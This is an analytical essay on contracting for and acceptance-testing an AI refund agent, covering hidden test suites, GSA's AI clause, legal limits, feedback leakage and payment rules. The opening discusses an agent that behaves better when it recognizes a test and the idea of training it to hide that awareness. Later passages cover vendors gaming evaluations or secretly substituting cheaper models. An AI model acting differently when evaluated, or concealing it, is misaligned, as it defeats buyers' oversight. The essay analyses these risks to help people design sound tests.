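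Cases drawn from real work make a test harder to recognize. AIAIAI.FYI advises software builders to use realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal the test. If every customer in the suite joined on the same day and the payment system always replies instantly, the agency should fix these details. But it shouldn't make acceptance depend on the agent never mentioning a test. A vendor could meet that condition by training the agent not to mention tests, which would leave its behavior otherwise unchanged and make the records less informative.

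Finally, the agency should compare the test results with a period of supervised use, in which clerks check every decision before any money is paid. Suppose the agent passes 190 of 200 test cases, but clerks approve only 350 of its first 400 real decisions. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, but it could still have an innocent cause, such as a harder mix of requests.

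To find out, the agency can copy some of those 400 requests into the test environment, with the records as they stood at the time, and run the same version of the agent on them. If the agent does much better there than it did on the same requests in the real system, the mix of requests can't be the reason. Either the agent is responding to the test environment, or the environment differs from the real system in some way that makes the work easier. Both would make the original score unreliable, so the contract should not make acceptance final until the agency has finished this comparison.

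## Secret tests and fair notice to the vendor

Hidden test cases protect a buyer against a product fitted to the test, but they require the vendor to promise a result on cases it has never seen. If the buyer also does the grading, the vendor may have no way to tell whether a failing grade was fair.

This uncertainty can also raise the price the buyer pays. Suppose a vendor spends $250,000 building the refund agent and is paid only if the agent passes. If the vendor is 95% sure of passing, it breaks even at a price of about $263,000. If it knows so little about the test that it is only 70% sure, it breaks even at about $357,000, and a cautious vendor may not bid at all.

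### The GSA clause in three versions

The General Services Administration (GSA) ran into this conflict in 2026 when it drafted a standard contract clause for AI. The clause gives agencies a right to test a system during the contract and doesn't make acceptance depend on a score. But vendors still worried, as they would with an acceptance test, about what the test contains and what would happen if their system failed.

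Under the March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), agencies could test the deployed system "at any time" with their own benchmarks. They could test for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else the government chose. Vendors had to supply the tools for running the tests. Agencies could share the results but didn't have to reveal the test cases or methods, even if the system failed.

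The March draft also classed the benchmarks as government data, which helps keep them secret. A vendor could not train on them, and its staff could look at them only when strictly necessary, with every access logged and visible to the government. An agency whose vendor hosts the agent needs a rule like this, because every test request passes through the vendor's servers.

GSA published a second draft of its proposed AI clause in June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) explains that agencies could still test without warning, but would have to disclose their benchmarks and methods if they cited biased AI as the basis for an adverse action. According to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the vendor would also get written notice and a chance to fix the problem before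 the agency terminated the contract for cause.

That was a real improvement, but it came late in the process. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, complained that a vendor would see the methods only when the agency was already pursuing termination. The draft also set no minimum time for the fix.

GSA issued the current version as a class deviation, a change to its own rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. It became effective on October 19. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, lists agentic systems among the products it covers, so it could apply to a refund agent bought through GSA. The terms changed quite a lot over the three versions:

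| Term | March draft | June draft | October clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government testing | At any time, with its own benchmarks | The same | Automated assessments on the same subjects |
| Vendor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to make the AI truthful and politically neutral | Must ensure that it is | "Reasonable efforts" toward accurate, objective answers |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | The same | At any time |
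| Vendor's liability for removing the system after a termination for cause | Reasonable costs, with no cap | A cap set by the contracting officer | At most 25% of the affected order |

*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) is the source for the October terms. The cap and the "reasonable efforts" standard make the vendor's risk much easier to price. But the agency's right to suspend use no longer depends on a performance problem, so a vendor could pass every test and still lose the work. A vendor should not assume that June's duty to disclose the benchmarks still applies, and should ask the contracting officer to state in the order whether it does.

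Vendors must still provide documents about their own testing methods on request. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes the Electronic Frontier Foundation's Corynne McSherry, who said she didn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final text was much better than the drafts, but said it still left an official some room to "force the hand of a vendor".

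### The software industry's objections

The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce, filed objections to the June draft on July 23. Its main complaint about testing was that vendors couldn't build to "known and objective specifications" if each agency wrote its own tests and kept them secret.

This complaint combines two problems: secret test cases and a vague standard. A vendor can build to the agency's refund rules without seeing the 200 requests, just as a learner can prepare for a driving test without knowing the route, because the rules of the road are public. But the June draft kept the cases secret and also left the standard so vague that two agencies could easily disagree about whether an answer was "neutral". The alliance was right about that draft, though its objection is much weaker against hidden refund cases with published rules.

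The alliance wanted agencies to use widely accepted public benchmarks instead. That would give vendors plenty of notice, but contamination can inflate scores on public benchmarks, and none of them contains this agency's refund rules. M-25-22 also says agencies should keep their test data from the vendor. Even the Association for Competitive Technology, which wanted more disclosure, acknowledged the concern that companies would build a model to pass one specific test.

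The alliance also objected that the draft set no limits on the scope, frequency or method of testing. Frequency matters because a good agent sometimes fails by chance. An agent with a 97% success rate passes the refund test 96% of the time. If the agency runs a new version of that test every quarter for three years, the agent has about a 39% chance of failing at least once. With monthly tests, the chance is about 77%. So a contract that allows repeated testing should limit the number of tests, and one failure should lead to a larger test rather than termination.

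To reduce disruption, the alliance asked for reasonable advance notice of each test. Notice of the exact date would let a dishonest vendor switch to a better model for the day. The agency can instead agree to four tests a year and 200 requests per test, and keep the dates secret.

According to the alliance, some vendors can't currently provide the automated testing tools the draft required, and they don't know what to build if they can't see the tests. It also pointed out that M-25-22 lets agencies leave testing to the vendor where appropriate. The refund agency can avoid most of the tooling problem by sending test requests through the connection it uses for real ones. The vendor would still have to connect the agent to a practice payment system, so the contract should describe that system before the vendor sets its price. The vendor can run its own tests, but the agency also needs an independent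 result.

The alliance's concerns about trade secrets and duplicated security reviews apply less to this kind of test. Someone who submits refund requests and checks the payments learns little more about the product than an ordinary customer does. If the tester also reads the agent's internal logs, a confidentiality clause can protect them. A FedRAMP security review doesn't show whether the agent refunds the right amount, so testing for that doesn't duplicate the review.

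The last objection concerned liability. The alliance thought it unreasonable to charge vendors for removing a system when its outputs vary and the government's judgment is unpredictable. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, added in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that bidders couldn't evaluate the risk while the cap was blank. The 25% cap in the October clause deals with the coalition's complaint. On a $400,000 order, the vendor could owe at most $100,000 for removal, and a vendor that expects a 5% chance of owing that much can add $5,000 to its price. The alliance's complaint remains valid wherever the standard is vague.

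Both associations also argued that many vendors don't control the underlying model. That argument is good when the vendor only resells access to a model. But the refund vendor chose its model and wrote the agent's instructions, so it is reasonable to hold it responsible for the result.

### How a buyer can game the test

A buyer that controls a secret suite can fail almost any product. The crudest way is to include cases that no agent can pass. The refund contract allows 10 failures, so the buyer needs only 11 impossible cases to reject a perfect agent.

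A more subtle method uses only fair cases. Suppose closed accounts make up 5% of real requests, and the agency knows from a pilot that the agent handles only 60% of them correctly, compared with 98% of other requests. A suite with the same mix would have ten closed-account cases, and the agent's expected score would be about 192, so it would probably pass. If the agency includes 40 such cases instead, the expected score is about 181, and the agent will almost certainly fail. The vendor could examine every case afterward and find each one fair, so it would see the problem only if it knew the real proportion of closed accounts.

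The buyer can also change the standard after delivery. It might start failing letters that don't cite the relevant rule, or decide that the agent should have sent certain requests to a clerk. If an AI model grades the letters, the buyer can change the standard by adding one sentence to the model's instructions, without changing any test case.

A buyer might want an agent to fail its tests because a competitor is cheaper, the agency's budget has shrunk, or a new director dislikes the project. The Association for Competitive Technology warned that evaluation methods could change with a new administration, or because an official was unhappy with how a company had negotiated. It cited the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic as a sign that the risk was more than theoretical.

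### Legal limits on refusing a product

American contract law gives the vendor some protection. Section 1-304 of the Uniform Commercial Code requires good faith in performing and enforcing a contract, and the Code defines good faith as honesty and observing reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing. Most states apply a similar duty to contracts outside the Code.

In *Neumiller Farms v. Cornett* (1979), the Alabama Supreme Court limited a buyer who controlled the acceptance test. Growers had agreed to sell potatoes at $4.25 per hundredweight, on condition that the potatoes made chips to the buyer's satisfaction. After the market price fell to $2, the buyer began rejecting loads, saying they didn't chip well. Its agent had said he could buy potatoes all day for $2. The court upheld a verdict for the growers because a buyer can't claim dissatisfaction just to escape a bad bargain.

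The potato contract contained a condition of satisfaction, meaning that the buyer had to pay only if satisfied with the goods. When such a contract concerns taste, as with a portrait, courts usually let the buyer refuse to pay if the dissatisfaction is honest. When it concerns quality that others can judge, they tend to ask whether a reasonable person would be satisfied.

In *Morin Building Products v. Baystone Construction* (1983), a federal appeals court applied the second standard to aluminum siding for a General Motors plant. General Motors had rejected the siding because the finish didn't look uniform when viewed from an acute angle in bright sunlight. The contract left acceptability strictly to the owner, but the court doubted that the parties had meant to let the owner reject a factory wall for its appearance.

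A secret suite can make a numerical pass mark almost equivalent to a condition of satisfaction. If nobody but the buyer can inspect the cases or the grading, the vendor learns little more from "the agent scored 184" than from "we are not satisfied". Refund decisions follow written rules that others can check, so a court would probably apply the reasonable-person standard unless the contract clearly stated otherwise.

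These protections have limits. An agency can probably reject an agent that honestly scored 184, even if the agency welcomes the reason to do so. A vendor that suspects bad faith also has to prove it, and few buyers admit their motives as the potato agent did. In disputes with the federal government, courts presume that officials acted in good faith, and a contractor needs strong evidence to show otherwise. A contractor has a better chance if it can show that an inspector applied a stricter standard than the contract required, because it can then usually claim the added cost as a "constructive change" without proving a bad motive.

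Procurement law also requires some notice before the contract exists. In most large U.S. federal competitions, the solicitation has to state the significant factors the agency will use to compare bids and the relative importance of those factors. Under the codified Federal Acquisition Regulation, the agency doesn't have to disclose its rating method. The EU's Court of Justice ruled similarly in *TNS Dimarso* (2016) that a public body doesn't have to publish its scoring method in advance as long as the method doesn't alter the published criteria or their weights.

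These rules apply to choosing a vendor rather than accepting its product. If the refund agency compares bidders on a hidden suite, it should therefore announce that test performance counts and how much, but it can keep the requests secret. Publishing the criteria and keeping the cases private also works well for acceptance.

### Public rules with hidden cases

The agency can publish everything the vendor needs to build a good agent and withhold only the test cases. The Association for Competitive Technology asked for something like this as a minimum. It wanted the government to provide a general description of the benchmarks at the time of contracting and not change it later.

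The refund agency can disclose much more. It can publish its refund rules, the actions that fail a run, the grading rules, the pass mark and the number of attempts. It can also publish the number of cases of each type, such as ten involving closed accounts. Publishing these counts prevents the agency from filling the suite with cases that target an agent's known weakness, and it reveals only what a vendor should prepare for.

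The practice cases should come from the same source as the hidden ones. Suppose the agency has 700 old requests that two clerks have checked. It sorts them by type and divides each type at random, giving the vendor 100 practice cases in total and keeping 200 for the acceptance test and 200 for each of two retests. If the agency wrote easy practice cases by hand and took the hidden ones from real complaints, the vendor would prepare for the wrong test.

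Random division also makes the two sets about equally hard. If the agent does much worse on the hidden cases, either the vendor has overfitted it or something is wrong with those cases or their grading. The parties should find out which.

The practice cases give the vendor only a rough estimate of its agent's success rate. For a score of 97 out of 100, the 95% interval runs from about 92% to 99%. An agent at the lower end would pass the acceptance test about 7% of the time, and one at the upper end would almost always pass. A vendor that wants a better estimate can write more cases using the published rules.

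### Fingerprints, custody and appeals

The vendor still has to trust that the agency won't change the hidden cases after seeing the agent. A cryptographic hash removes most of the need for that trust. SHA-256, a standard hashing method, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from the string.

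Before delivery, the agency computes the fingerprint of a file containing the hidden cases, the acceptable outcomes, the grading program and any instructions to an AI grader. It gives the fingerprint to the vendor. If a dispute arises later, the agency shows the file to the vendor or a neutral expert, who recomputes the fingerprint and checks that it matches. The file should also list which cases belong to which test. Otherwise the agency could put 600 cases in the file and pick the hardest 200 once it knew the agent's weaknesses.

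A separate fingerprint for each test case lets the agency reveal the failed cases without exposing the rest. The agency should add random text to each case before computing its fingerprint. Otherwise, a vendor could guess the wording of a short case and check the guess against the fingerprint.

The fingerprint proves only that the cases haven't changed, so a suite with an impossible case can still have a valid fingerprint. The buyer and vendor can have a third party hold the suite, much as software buyers sometimes have an escrow company hold a vendor's source code. Before the test, the custodian can confirm that a known correct solution passes every case and that the mix of cases matches the published one. It can then run the test and report the score.

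A custodian protects the agency too, because neither the vendor nor the agency's own staff can get an early copy of the tests. If the vendor hosts the agent, the contract should also restrict and log the vendor's access to the test requests, as GSA's March draft did.

After a failure, the vendor should receive the failed cases in full, including the records, the acceptable outcomes, the agent's actions and the grader's reason. The vendor needs them to fix the product or to argue that the agency made a mistake. GSA's June draft required disclosure only to support an adverse action. For an acceptance test, refusing the product or withholding payment should be enough to require disclosure.

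The vendor should also be able to appeal individual test cases. A reviewer whom both parties accept, perhaps an experienced clerk from another permit office, can decide whether the published rules support the expected outcome, but shouldn't decide whether the agent is good enough overall.

The contract has to specify how a successful appeal changes the score. Suppose the agent passes 187 of the 200 cases, and the reviewer finds that four of its 13 failures came from faulty cases. If the contract removes those cases and requires 95% of the rest, the agent passes with 187 out of 196. If the pass mark stays at 190, the agent fails, even though it might have passed without the agency's mistakes.

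Vendors will appeal only the failures, so appeals can raise a score but never lower it. A faulty test case may also have credited the agent with a wrong decision. The reviewer should also check a random sample of the passes, and the contract should treat errors in either direction the same way.

### How feedback leaks a hidden test

A vendor can learn the answers to hidden test cases it has never seen if the buyer keeps reporting scores on the same cases. *The Ladder* (Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, 2015) describes how this can happen in machine learning competitions.

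Suppose a test has 200 cases, each with two possible answers, "refund" or "refuse". The vendor submits a random list of answers, and the agency reports the score. Random lists average 100 correct answers, but some score 107 and others 93. A list that scores above 100 contains slightly more right answers than wrong ones. If a list scores below 100, the vendor reverses every answer in it to get a list that scores above 100.

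Suppose a secret test has 200 cases with two possible answers each, and the vendor sees the total score for every list of answers it submits. The vendor submits 100 random lists, reverses every answer in the lists that score below 100, and then takes the majority answer for each case. The combined list will score about 143 on average, although nobody has read a request. On 200 new cases, the vendor would be guessing again and would score about 100.

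No agency would allow 100 attempts, and a real refund case has more than two possible outcomes. But an honest vendor does something similar, more slowly, when it changes its agent after each test and keeps the changes that raise the score. Some of those changes will improve the agent's results only on the hidden cases.

How much the vendor can learn depends on what the agency reports. Case-by-case results give the vendor the answers to 200 yes-or-no questions, one for each test case. An exact score gives at most about as much information as the answers to eight such questions, and a bare pass or fail gives the answer to one.

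If the agency tells the vendor only "pass" or "fail" and stops testing at the first pass, the vendor learns very little about the hidden cases. It hears only "fail" before each new attempt, so nothing else about the cases can influence its next version. If the agency reuses the same 200 cases for three attempts, the chance that a poor agent gets through is therefore at most three times the chance on one attempt. For agents with a 92% success rate, that limit is about 21%. The limit holds only if the vendor can't read the test requests on its own servers.

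A vendor told only that its agent failed doesn't know what to fix, which is the unfairness that disclosure was supposed to prevent. The agency can reveal the failures and use new test cases for the retest, or it can reuse the same cases and reveal almost nothing. For a single contract with two or three attempts, the first option is clearly better.

Replacing only the cases that the agency has disclosed saves work, but it can raise the agent's score on a retest even if the agent hasn't improved. Suppose the agent passes 185 of the 200 cases, and the agency discloses the 15 failures and replaces them with new cases. If the agent always gives the same answer to the same request, an unchanged version will pass all 185 old cases again and probably 14 of the 15 new ones, which raises its score to about 199.

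New cases are harder to supply when many buyers share a suite, as a group of permit offices might. Hundreds of agent versions from dozens of vendors could be tested on the same hidden cases. Two methods from 2015 can make a hidden set last longer.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the first in *The Reusable Holdout*. The tester has a practice set and a hidden holdout set. For each submission, a program compares the scores on the two. If they are close, it reports only the practice score, so the vendor learns almost nothing new about the hidden cases. If they differ by more than a threshold, it reports the hidden score with a small random error added. The program also adds randomness to the threshold, and it stops answering after too many large differences.

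The researchers tried this on simulated data in which the right answers were random, so true accuracy could not exceed 50%. An analyst who consulted an ordinary holdout set while choosing which variables to use scored about 63% on it. With the new method, the reported score stayed close to 50%.

Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, is simpler. It reports a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. The random lists in the earlier example would produce very little feedback, because most wouldn't beat the previous best by that margin.

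Both methods work best with large hidden sets, because the random errors and margins must be big enough to hide individual cases. On a 200-case suite with a pass mark of 190, even a four-case margin could obscure the difference between a pass and a clear failure. The permit offices could use the Ladder on a shared set of several thousand cases to show vendors whether they are improving. Each office would then base its acceptance decision on a few hundred cases that no vendor has received a score on.

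## Payment, liability and new versions after acceptance

Under the simplest payment rule, the agency pays the vendor the full price for a score of 190 and nothing for 189. On a $400,000 contract, a single case can then determine whether a vendor near the pass mark gets $400,000 or nothing, even though chance alone typically moves the score by about three cases. Both parties will argue hard over that case, and a dishonest vendor has a strong incentive to cheat on it.

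### What a result can trigger

A contract can attach several consequences to a score, and most contracts need more than one:

| Consequence | How it might work | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full payment | $400,000 for 190 or more | Everything can depend on one case |
| Staged payment | $160,000 after the acceptance test, $160,000 after two months of supervised use and $80,000 after six months | The vendor waits longer for its money and may charge for that |
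| Price cut | $340,000 for a score of 185 to 189 | The agency may end up with a weaker agent |
| Cure period | 30 days to fix the agent, then a new test | A poor agent gets another chance to pass by luck |
| Termination | The agency can leave after a second failure and recover any advance payments | The agency has to start buying again |

Staged payment suits AI agents because supervised use can reveal problems that the acceptance test missed. If the agency has already paid in full by then, it has to ask for money back.

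A price cut for lower scores lets in weaker agents. An agent with a true success rate of 93% has a 17% chance of reaching 190 and a 67% chance of reaching 185, so under the terms in the table the agency will probably buy it, either at full price or at the discount. Suppose the agent handles 24,000 requests a year and each error costs $40 to put right. An agent at 93% then costs the agency $38,400 a year more than one at 97%. The $60,000 discount covers that difference for about 19 months, so over a five-year contract the agency would lose more than it saved.

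The agency should keep a note of how it arrived at the $60,000, because American courts can treat a fixed deduction as a penalty and refuse to enforce it if it is out of proportion to any likely loss. An agent that takes a forbidden action, such as sending money to the wrong people, should fail outright rather than be accepted at a discount.

### How payment shifts a vendor's effort

Paying for a test score also affects the parts of the job the test leaves out. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in their 1991 paper *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, but the employer can measure only some of them. The worker dislikes effort and risk, and pay rises linearly with the measured results.

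With one measured task and one unmeasured task, the best rate of bonus is

bonus = (B₁ − s × B₂) / (1 + R)

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured one. The worker drops s units of effort on the unmeasured task for each unit added to the measured one. R is larger when the measurement is noisier or the worker is more averse to risk.

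Suppose the refund suite checks the agent's refund decisions but not whether its letters make sense. A day of engineering on refund decisions saves the agency $2,000, and a day on letters saves it $1,500 in phone calls from confused customers. If the vendor takes each extra day for refund decisions away from letters, s is 1. The top of the fraction is then $2,000 minus $1,500, or $500, so the agency should reward the measured work far less than its $2,000 value suggests. If a day on letters were worth more than $2,000, the agency would do better to pay no bonus.

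Unlike a single worker, a software company can hire more engineers, so s may be well below 1. It may also write good letters anyway, to protect its reputation. Still, a vendor with a deadline and a pass mark will put its engineers on the failing test cases first.

The obvious remedy is to measure the letters too. Where that costs too much, Holmström and Milgrom's analysis supports weaker bonuses or giving the hard-to-measure tasks to somebody else. The agency could have its clerks write standard letters and let the agent fill in only the amounts.

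OMB encourages federal agencies to use performance-based contracts, but tells them to consider whether their metrics match the outcomes they want and can measure baseline performance. For the refund agency, that means measuring its clerks' accuracy on refunds before offering a bonus for exceeding it.

### Payment per resolved request

Some companies charge for each request their customer-service agents resolve, and a buyer could use this arrangement instead of an acceptance test. The software company Intercom charges 99 cents per resolution for its agent, Fin, according to Stripe, which supplies Intercom's billing software. At that price, resolving all 6,000 requests in the refund agency's backlog would cost $5,940.

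When the buyer pays per resolution, nobody has to write test cases, and the vendor has no suite to overfit to. The vendor also earns little from an agent that customers find useless. But the payment depends on what counts as "resolved", and the vendor usually writes that definition.

Under Fin's terms, a resolution is either confirmed or assumed. It is confirmed when the customer indicates that the answer was satisfactory, for instance by typing "Ok thanks", and assumed when the customer leaves after the last answer without asking for more help.

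If the agent wrongly tells the man who paid twice for his permit that there was only one payment, and he gives up, the conversation counts as an assumed resolution and the vendor earns 99 cents.

Zendesk, which sells competing software, argues in its marketing that a conversation isn't resolved just because it ends. Its agents wait 72 hours to see whether the customer comes back. An AI model then evaluates the conversation. If the model classifies the customer's need as met, Zendesk calls the resolution "verified". Otherwise, it is only "contained". This definition is better, but the model checks only the text of the conversation. If the agent promises a refund and the payment later fails, the conversation will still look fine.

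Customers have complained about false resolutions. In a 2024 forum thread, Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!*, a customer with 14 support staff reported about 1,300 automated resolutions in 30 days, many of them false. The customer's plan included 210 a month, and the customer expected to pay over $10,000 more a year. This is a single account from more than two years ago. In May 2026, Zendesk (2026) introduced a table that shows buyers which tickets it counted as automated resolutions, so they can now check the count themselves.

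Sellers can increase the count of resolutions without helping anyone, for example by making it hard to reach a person or having the agent sound more certain than it should. Fin and Zendesk count at most one resolution per conversation, so a seller can't charge separately for each answer in the same chat. But a customer who returns two weeks later with the same problem may start a new conversation and generate a second fee.

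Buyers can cheat as well. For phone calls, Intercom doesn't charge if the caller asks to speak to a person. A buyer could avoid the charge by having the agent do most of the work and then invite every caller to ask for a person. However, Intercom does charge when the agent completes a procedure that the buyer set up to end with a handoff, so an agency that sends every disputed payment to a clerk this way could pay for requests that its own staff decide.

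The fee can also favor one answer over another. Intercom charges $9.99 when Fin decides a sales prospect meets the buyer's criteria and $0.99 when it decides the prospect doesn't. The buyer sets the criteria, but Intercom earns about ten times as much when Fin decides that a borderline prospect meets them. A refund agency should pay the same fee whether the agent approves or refuses a refund.

The biggest weakness of payment per resolution for the refund agency is that the fee is small compared with a wrong refund. If the agent gets 5% of 6,000 requests wrong and the agency catches every error, the vendor loses 300 fees, or $297, while the agency could have paid $25,500 to people who weren't owed it. Payment per resolution works well for questions such as opening hours, where a mistake does little harm. For refunds it can replace part of the price, but the agency still needs an acceptance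 test before the agent handles any money.

The agency can write a stricter definition that counts a request as resolved only if either the right refund has reached the account or the agent has correctly refused it, and the customer hasn't raised the same problem again within 60 days. Clerks can then check a random 10% of the resolutions. Since a false resolution earns the vendor 99 cents and the clerks catch one in ten, the deduction for each one caught has to be more than $9.90 to make false resolutions unprofitable.

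### When the buyer can leave at any time

A buyer who pays by the month or by the request can usually leave at any time, and this affects how much the vendor spends on quality. In *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026) study a provider that can secretly send each task to an expensive model or a cheap one. The client sees only the quality of the results, such as whether each one passes or fails. The client commits to a payment rule in advance but does not disclose its reasons for leaving.

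Several natural payment rules can fail. Under a flat fee, the provider is paid the same whichever model it uses, so it uses the cheap one. Paying only for a perfect record fails if the client leaves after the first failure, because the provider never gets paid.

Payment per success can fail too, if the client leaves after the first success. The provider then receives one payment however long it takes, so it compares the two models' average cost per success. In the researchers' example from a coding benchmark, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 61% of tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50%, but Opus cost about 3.4 times as much per task. Each success therefore cost about 2.8 times as much with Opus, so the provider would choose Sonnet.

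The refund agency is unlikely to leave after its first correct refund, so the vendor has less reason to worry in this example. But the agency might well leave after a bad month, and the vendor can't know in advance how bad the month would have to be.

The paper's main result is a rule that works however the client decides to leave. Let p be the expensive model's chance of passing and q the cheap model's. When the client leaves, it calculates

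M = (q/p)^passes × ((1 − q)/(1 − p))^failures

M compares how likely the whole record is under the cheap model with how likely it is under the expensive one. The client pays a fixed sum if M is 1 or less, which means the record is at least as likely under the expensive model. Otherwise, the client pays nothing.

Suppose the vendor's good model gets 97% of refund requests right, its cheap one gets 90% right, and clerks check 200 requests a month. One failure then cancels about 16 passes. If the agency leaves after one month, the vendor gets paid if the clerks have found at most 11 failures. If it leaves after two months, the limit is 23 failures in total.

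The payment depends on the extra cost of the good model, divided by how well the record distinguishes the two models on a scale from 0 to 1. If the good model costs $1,000 more a month and the agency is certain to leave after one month, the figure is about $1,040. The contract has to use the largest such figure to allow for every way the client might leave. That figure rises with the length of the contract because the extra cost accumulates.

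A good provider can still lose its payment through bad luck. The client can reduce this risk by also paying when M is somewhat above 1. If it pays whenever M is 20 or less, the risk is at most 5%, no matter when the client leaves. In the refund example, the provider could then have up to 14 failures in the first month and still be paid. The payment has to be larger, however, because a provider using the cheap model is also more likely to collect it.

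Buyers rarely know p and q, so Velasevic and colleagues also offer a version that needs only a promised success rate. A hypothetical auditor starts with $1 and bets against the promise before each result. If the provider keeps its promise, the auditor has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The client withholds payment if the auditor has more than $20 when it leaves.

The theory assumes that the client has enough bargaining power to set the terms, and it ignores competition between providers. It minimizes the most the client might pay, not the average, and the client pays the same sum whether it leaves after a month or a year. Few buyers would sign such a contract as it stands, though the researchers note that discounts and refunds could spread the payment out. A contract designed to deter the use of one cheap model may not deter every other substitute. In the researchers' tests on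 coding data, a single contract did deter all the other Claude models on the leaderboard, but the data came from only 50 tasks.

The refund agency could benefit from judging the vendor on its whole record, using a rule that both parties fix at the start. The vendor would then have a reason to run the better model all year, not only on the day of the acceptance test.

### Liability for false results

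A vendor that lies about its results can owe much more than the price of the product. If federal money pays for the refund agent, the main law is the False Claims Act. It covers anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment, or a false record that is material to such a claim. The vendor owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of $14,308 to $28,619 per claim at 2025 rates. An employee who reports the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered.

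"Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. If an engineer warns that the grader passes empty replies and the vendor submits the score anyway, the vendor would have trouble claiming that it didn't know.

In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a claim can also be false if it describes what the seller provided but omits a failure to meet an important requirement. A vendor that reports a score of 192 without mentioning four earlier failures would be taking a risk, particularly if the contract requires it to report every run. But the Court also set a demanding standard for which requirements are important enough. If the agency has often paid in full for agents it knew had scored 184, the vendor can argue that the pass mark didn't matter to the agency.

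Sellers have falsified acceptance tests before. Sapa Profiles, an aluminum manufacturer in Oregon, altered strength test results for many years. NASA blamed its metal for two failed satellite launches that cost more than $700 million. In 2019 the company agreed to pay $46 million to settle criminal charges and civil claims.

In private sales, a buyer can usually cancel the contract or claim damages if it reasonably relied on a vendor's false statement. Fraud can also lift a contract's limit on liability. The British broadcaster BSkyB hired the technology company EDS to build a customer-service system, and in 2010 the High Court found that EDS had lied about how quickly it could finish. The contract capped damages at £30 million, but the cap didn't apply to fraud, and the case settled for £318 million.

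Most inflated scores are reported in good faith, however. A vendor may report 97% without knowing that its supplier trained the model on the test cases. The buyer would then struggle to prove fraud, and many contracts say that the buyer relied on no promise outside the document. So the buyer should have the vendor warrant in the contract both the score and how it was measured. The vendor is then liable if the statement is false, even if it made an honest mistake.

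Regulators can also act. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found the tool was right only 53% of the time on general-purpose text, little better than chance. Workado had said it developed the tool on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been built to classify only academic writing.

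The test cases didn't match the work, which is a familiar problem, and a buyer that had run the tool on 100 of its own documents would have noticed. The settlement requires Workado to have reliable evidence for future accuracy claims and to notify its customers, but includes no fine. A buyer that wants its money back needs a remedy in its own contract.

### What the agency has accepted

Suppose the refund agent passes in March. In November, the supplier of its underlying model retires that model, and the vendor switches to a newer one. The agency's acceptance document still refers to "the refund agent", but nobody has tested the agent with the new model.

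If the contract defines the product only as a refund service, the vendor can argue that the agency has accepted the service and that the choice of model is its own internal matter. If the contract defines the product by its release manifest, a new model counts as a new delivery, and the agency can test it before accepting it. The second definition is much safer for the agency, though it needs an exception for trivial changes.

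The agency must also use some of its post-acceptance rights before the product changes substantially. A vendor could replace the model and then argue that the old defect belongs to a product that no longer exists. The contract should state that the vendor's changes don't end those rights.

OMB encourages federal agencies to write contracts that require a new version to meet performance standards before the vendor deploys it, or that require the vendor to return to the previous version if the new one falls short. It also suggests that agencies consider requiring notice before a vendor adds new AI features. None of these terms is mandatory, so an agency that wants them has to ask for them.

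### Notice and trial periods in the GSA clause

GSA's standard clause for AI is more specific about new versions. The March draft required vendors to make a "reasonable effort" to let the agency try a successor alongside the old model before replacing it. The trial would last at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The law firm PilieroMazza reports the same periods in the June draft.

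The October clause keeps them, according to Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*. It also has a rule for the common case in which another company controls the model:

| Situation | March draft | October clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The vendor replaces a model | Reasonable effort to give 30 or 15 days of trial access | The same periods, with reasonable efforts |
| An outside supplier retires a model | No separate rule | Notice within five business days of hearing from the supplier, and best efforts to give access to the successor as soon as it is available |
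| A change makes the AI less accurate or weakens its safeguards | Notice within seven days of identifying the change | The same |

The seven-day period, also reported by Will, starts when the vendor identifies the change. If the vendor takes two months to notice that its agent has become less accurate, it can still comply by telling the agency within seven days of noticing.

The trial periods let the agency test the new model but don't give the agency a right to refuse it. The agency should add a sentence requiring the old version to be kept running until the new one passes.

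That sentence won't help if the old version is no longer available. Zava cites Anthropic's notice of September 30, 2026, that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, which gave customers 61 days. If the refund vendor spends three weeks adapting its agent, the agency two weeks testing it and the vendor another two weeks fixing what the test found, only 12 days are left for a retest.

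A vendor also can't roll back to a model that its supplier has switched off. The vendor could keep a second, tested model as a backup, or run the agent on a model whose files it holds. Without either option, the agency needs enough clerks to take over for a few weeks. Zava also points out that testing tools can disappear, since OpenAI planned to close its Evals service on the same day the Claude model retired.

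### Freezing, retesting and monitoring

An agency has three main ways to deal with change:

| Method | What it costs | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Freezing the version | Almost nothing to run, but the agency goes without improvements and security fixes | New kinds of request, new attacks and, with a hosted agent, a secret switch |
| Retesting each new version | A test run, some of the clerks' time and a supply of hidden cases | Changes that nobody announces, and anything the suite doesn't cover |
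| Monitoring real requests | Clerks' time every month | Rare errors, and any harm that happens before the clerks notice |

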